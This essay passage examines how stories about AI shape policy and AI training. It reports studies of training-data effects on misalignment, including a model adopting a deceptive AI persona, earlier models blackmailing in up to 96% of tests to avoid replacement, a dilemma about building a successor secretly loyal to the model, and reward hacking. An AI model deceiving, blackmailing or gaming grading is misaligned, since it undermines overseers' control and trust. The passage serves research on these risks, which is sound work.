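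The *AI 2027* team wants a slowdown, and the scenario's sequel proposes one that the United States and China could verify. Critics think such stories strengthen the assumptions that make a slowdown hard. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* dismisses *AI 2027* as "speculative science fiction" in which the intelligence explosion is unstoppable. That is a little unfair, since the scenario has a slowdown ending, but that slowdown lasts only months, and a reader could easily conclude that a longer one is impossible.

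Dario Amodei has written that believing doom is inevitable is "both a false and self-fulfilling belief," a remark quoted in the online discussion *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*. Yet Transformer counts him among the people who did most to spread the idea that democracies must build powerful AI before China does, and that idea can also be self-fulfilling.

### Catastrophe stories in AI policy

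Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that narratives of AI catastrophe already shape policy. In September 2023, for example, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning about extinction from AI in a speech to the European Parliament. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. The papers often described AI in human terms and seldom discussed the companies, infrastructure and politics that any such catastrophe would depend on.

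The review is good evidence about the papers, but it can't show that narratives changed policy, because it didn't study how officials made decisions. "Narrative" is also a broad term here, since it includes the warning that von der Leyen repeated, which was a short public statement signed by AI scientists, with no plot. Grba (2026) makes a similarly broad claim, that speculation about AI influences research, industry and politics.

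Catastrophe stories and race stories appeal to different fears, and those fears can lead to opposite demands, as they did over California's bill SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety, which had organized the extinction statement, helped draft the bill to require safety tests and make companies liable for certain harms. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for an opponents' website that warned the bill would let China take the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though his veto doesn't show that the argument about China persuaded him.

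The two fears can also reinforce each other. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to own one. A government that believes AI could become all-powerful but doubts that it would cause a catastrophe will want to build it first.

Role-play exercises could have the same effects on their players. Adler has described how a session changed his thinking, but the main published studies of Intelligence Rising and Robot Insurgency report what players did and recommended, without comparing their beliefs before and after. Organizers could measure the effects by asking players, at the start and end of a session, how dangerous a race is and how likely the rival is to hold back. If players left with more fear of AI and less trust in China, the exercise might be encouraging the race it warns about.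 Asking again six months later would show whether the change lasted.

### Stories in the training data

Stories about AI may also affect how AI systems behave. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, including stories about murderous computers and technical papers about how AIs might deceive people. In March 2025, the DeepMind researcher Alex Turner warned in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that training a model to predict such text may make it more likely to adopt bad goals. Others had discussed similar ideas, but Turner's post led to a direct test.

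Turner noticed that the misbehavior of real models closely matches what people had predicted online. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* gives three possible reasons: the predictions may have been right, researchers may look only for the behavior they expect, or the predictions may have taught the models to behave that way. One early example supports the third reason. During training, Claude 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's published research, probably because it had learned from transcripts of those experiments. Turner still called the general hypothesis that writing about AI misbehavior can cause it "pretty hypothetical."

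In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models from scratch on different collections of text. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained others on the ordinary web text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved either badly or well.

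The researchers then gave each model thousands of invented dilemmas with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. They based one dilemma on a passage from *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 plans its successor. The model had to choose between building a successor that follows its developers' goals and one that is secretly loyal to the model.

Finally, the researchers gave the models the kind of later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action on the main set of questions. In the last column, they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

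| Text the model learned from | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AIs added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Badly behaved AIs added only near the end | 67% | 42% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9% | 9% |

The documents about bad AIs had a small effect when they were spread throughout training, and none on a separate set of questions that the documents didn't cover. After later training, that model did better than the one trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train out of a model that is already familiar with it. The same kind of documents did more lasting harm when they were introduced late, and that effect also appeared on the separate questions.

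The 45% and 51% figures are hard to interpret because a model that guessed at random would score 50%. The model trained on ordinary text was also the most likely to favor an answer based on its position in the list. The researchers asked every question in both orders, so this bias also pulls a model's score toward 50%. Some of the gap between 45% and 31% may therefore reflect confusion rather than a tendency toward bad behavior. The 67% and 9% figures are too far from 50% for guessing to explain. But Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to train each model several times, so they don't know how much the results would vary by chance.

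The experiment provides less evidence about fiction than its results might suggest, because the filter removed ordinary writing about AI as well as villains like HAL 9000, and the added documents included news articles and textbook chapters alongside stories. When the researchers tried fiction alone, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a kind AI companion, it worked much worse than documents that described good behavior directly. This is evidence against an idea that Transformer attributes to the *AI 2027* team, that developers could make AI safe by giving it a million stories about AIs that cooperate with humans.

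Anthropic reports better results with its own, much larger models in *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026. Stories about admirable AIs improved Claude's behavior when researchers combined them with documents about the principles Claude is meant to follow. Together, they could cut misbehavior in tests like the blackmail scenario to less than a third. The company blamed the original blackmail on internet text that portrays AI as evil, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*. Some earlier models had used blackmail in up to 96% of tests, and newer ones had stopped.

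Training on good stories could have fixed the problem whatever caused it, so the improvement doesn't prove that bad stories were to blame. An AI with almost any goal has some reason to avoid being replaced, and it could work that out without having read any science fiction. To find the cause, Anthropic would have to train a large model without the stories about evil AI and see whether it still resorts to blackmail.

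A model can also learn to express a belief without changing how it behaves. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used artificial documents to teach a model that a well-behaved AI can reward hack, meaning exploit flaws in how a task is graded. The aim was for the model to learn to cheat on its tasks without becoming worse in other ways. The model defended the belief even in debates, but it still misbehaved more widely. A simple instruction during training that presented the cheating as acceptable prevented this wider misbehavior.
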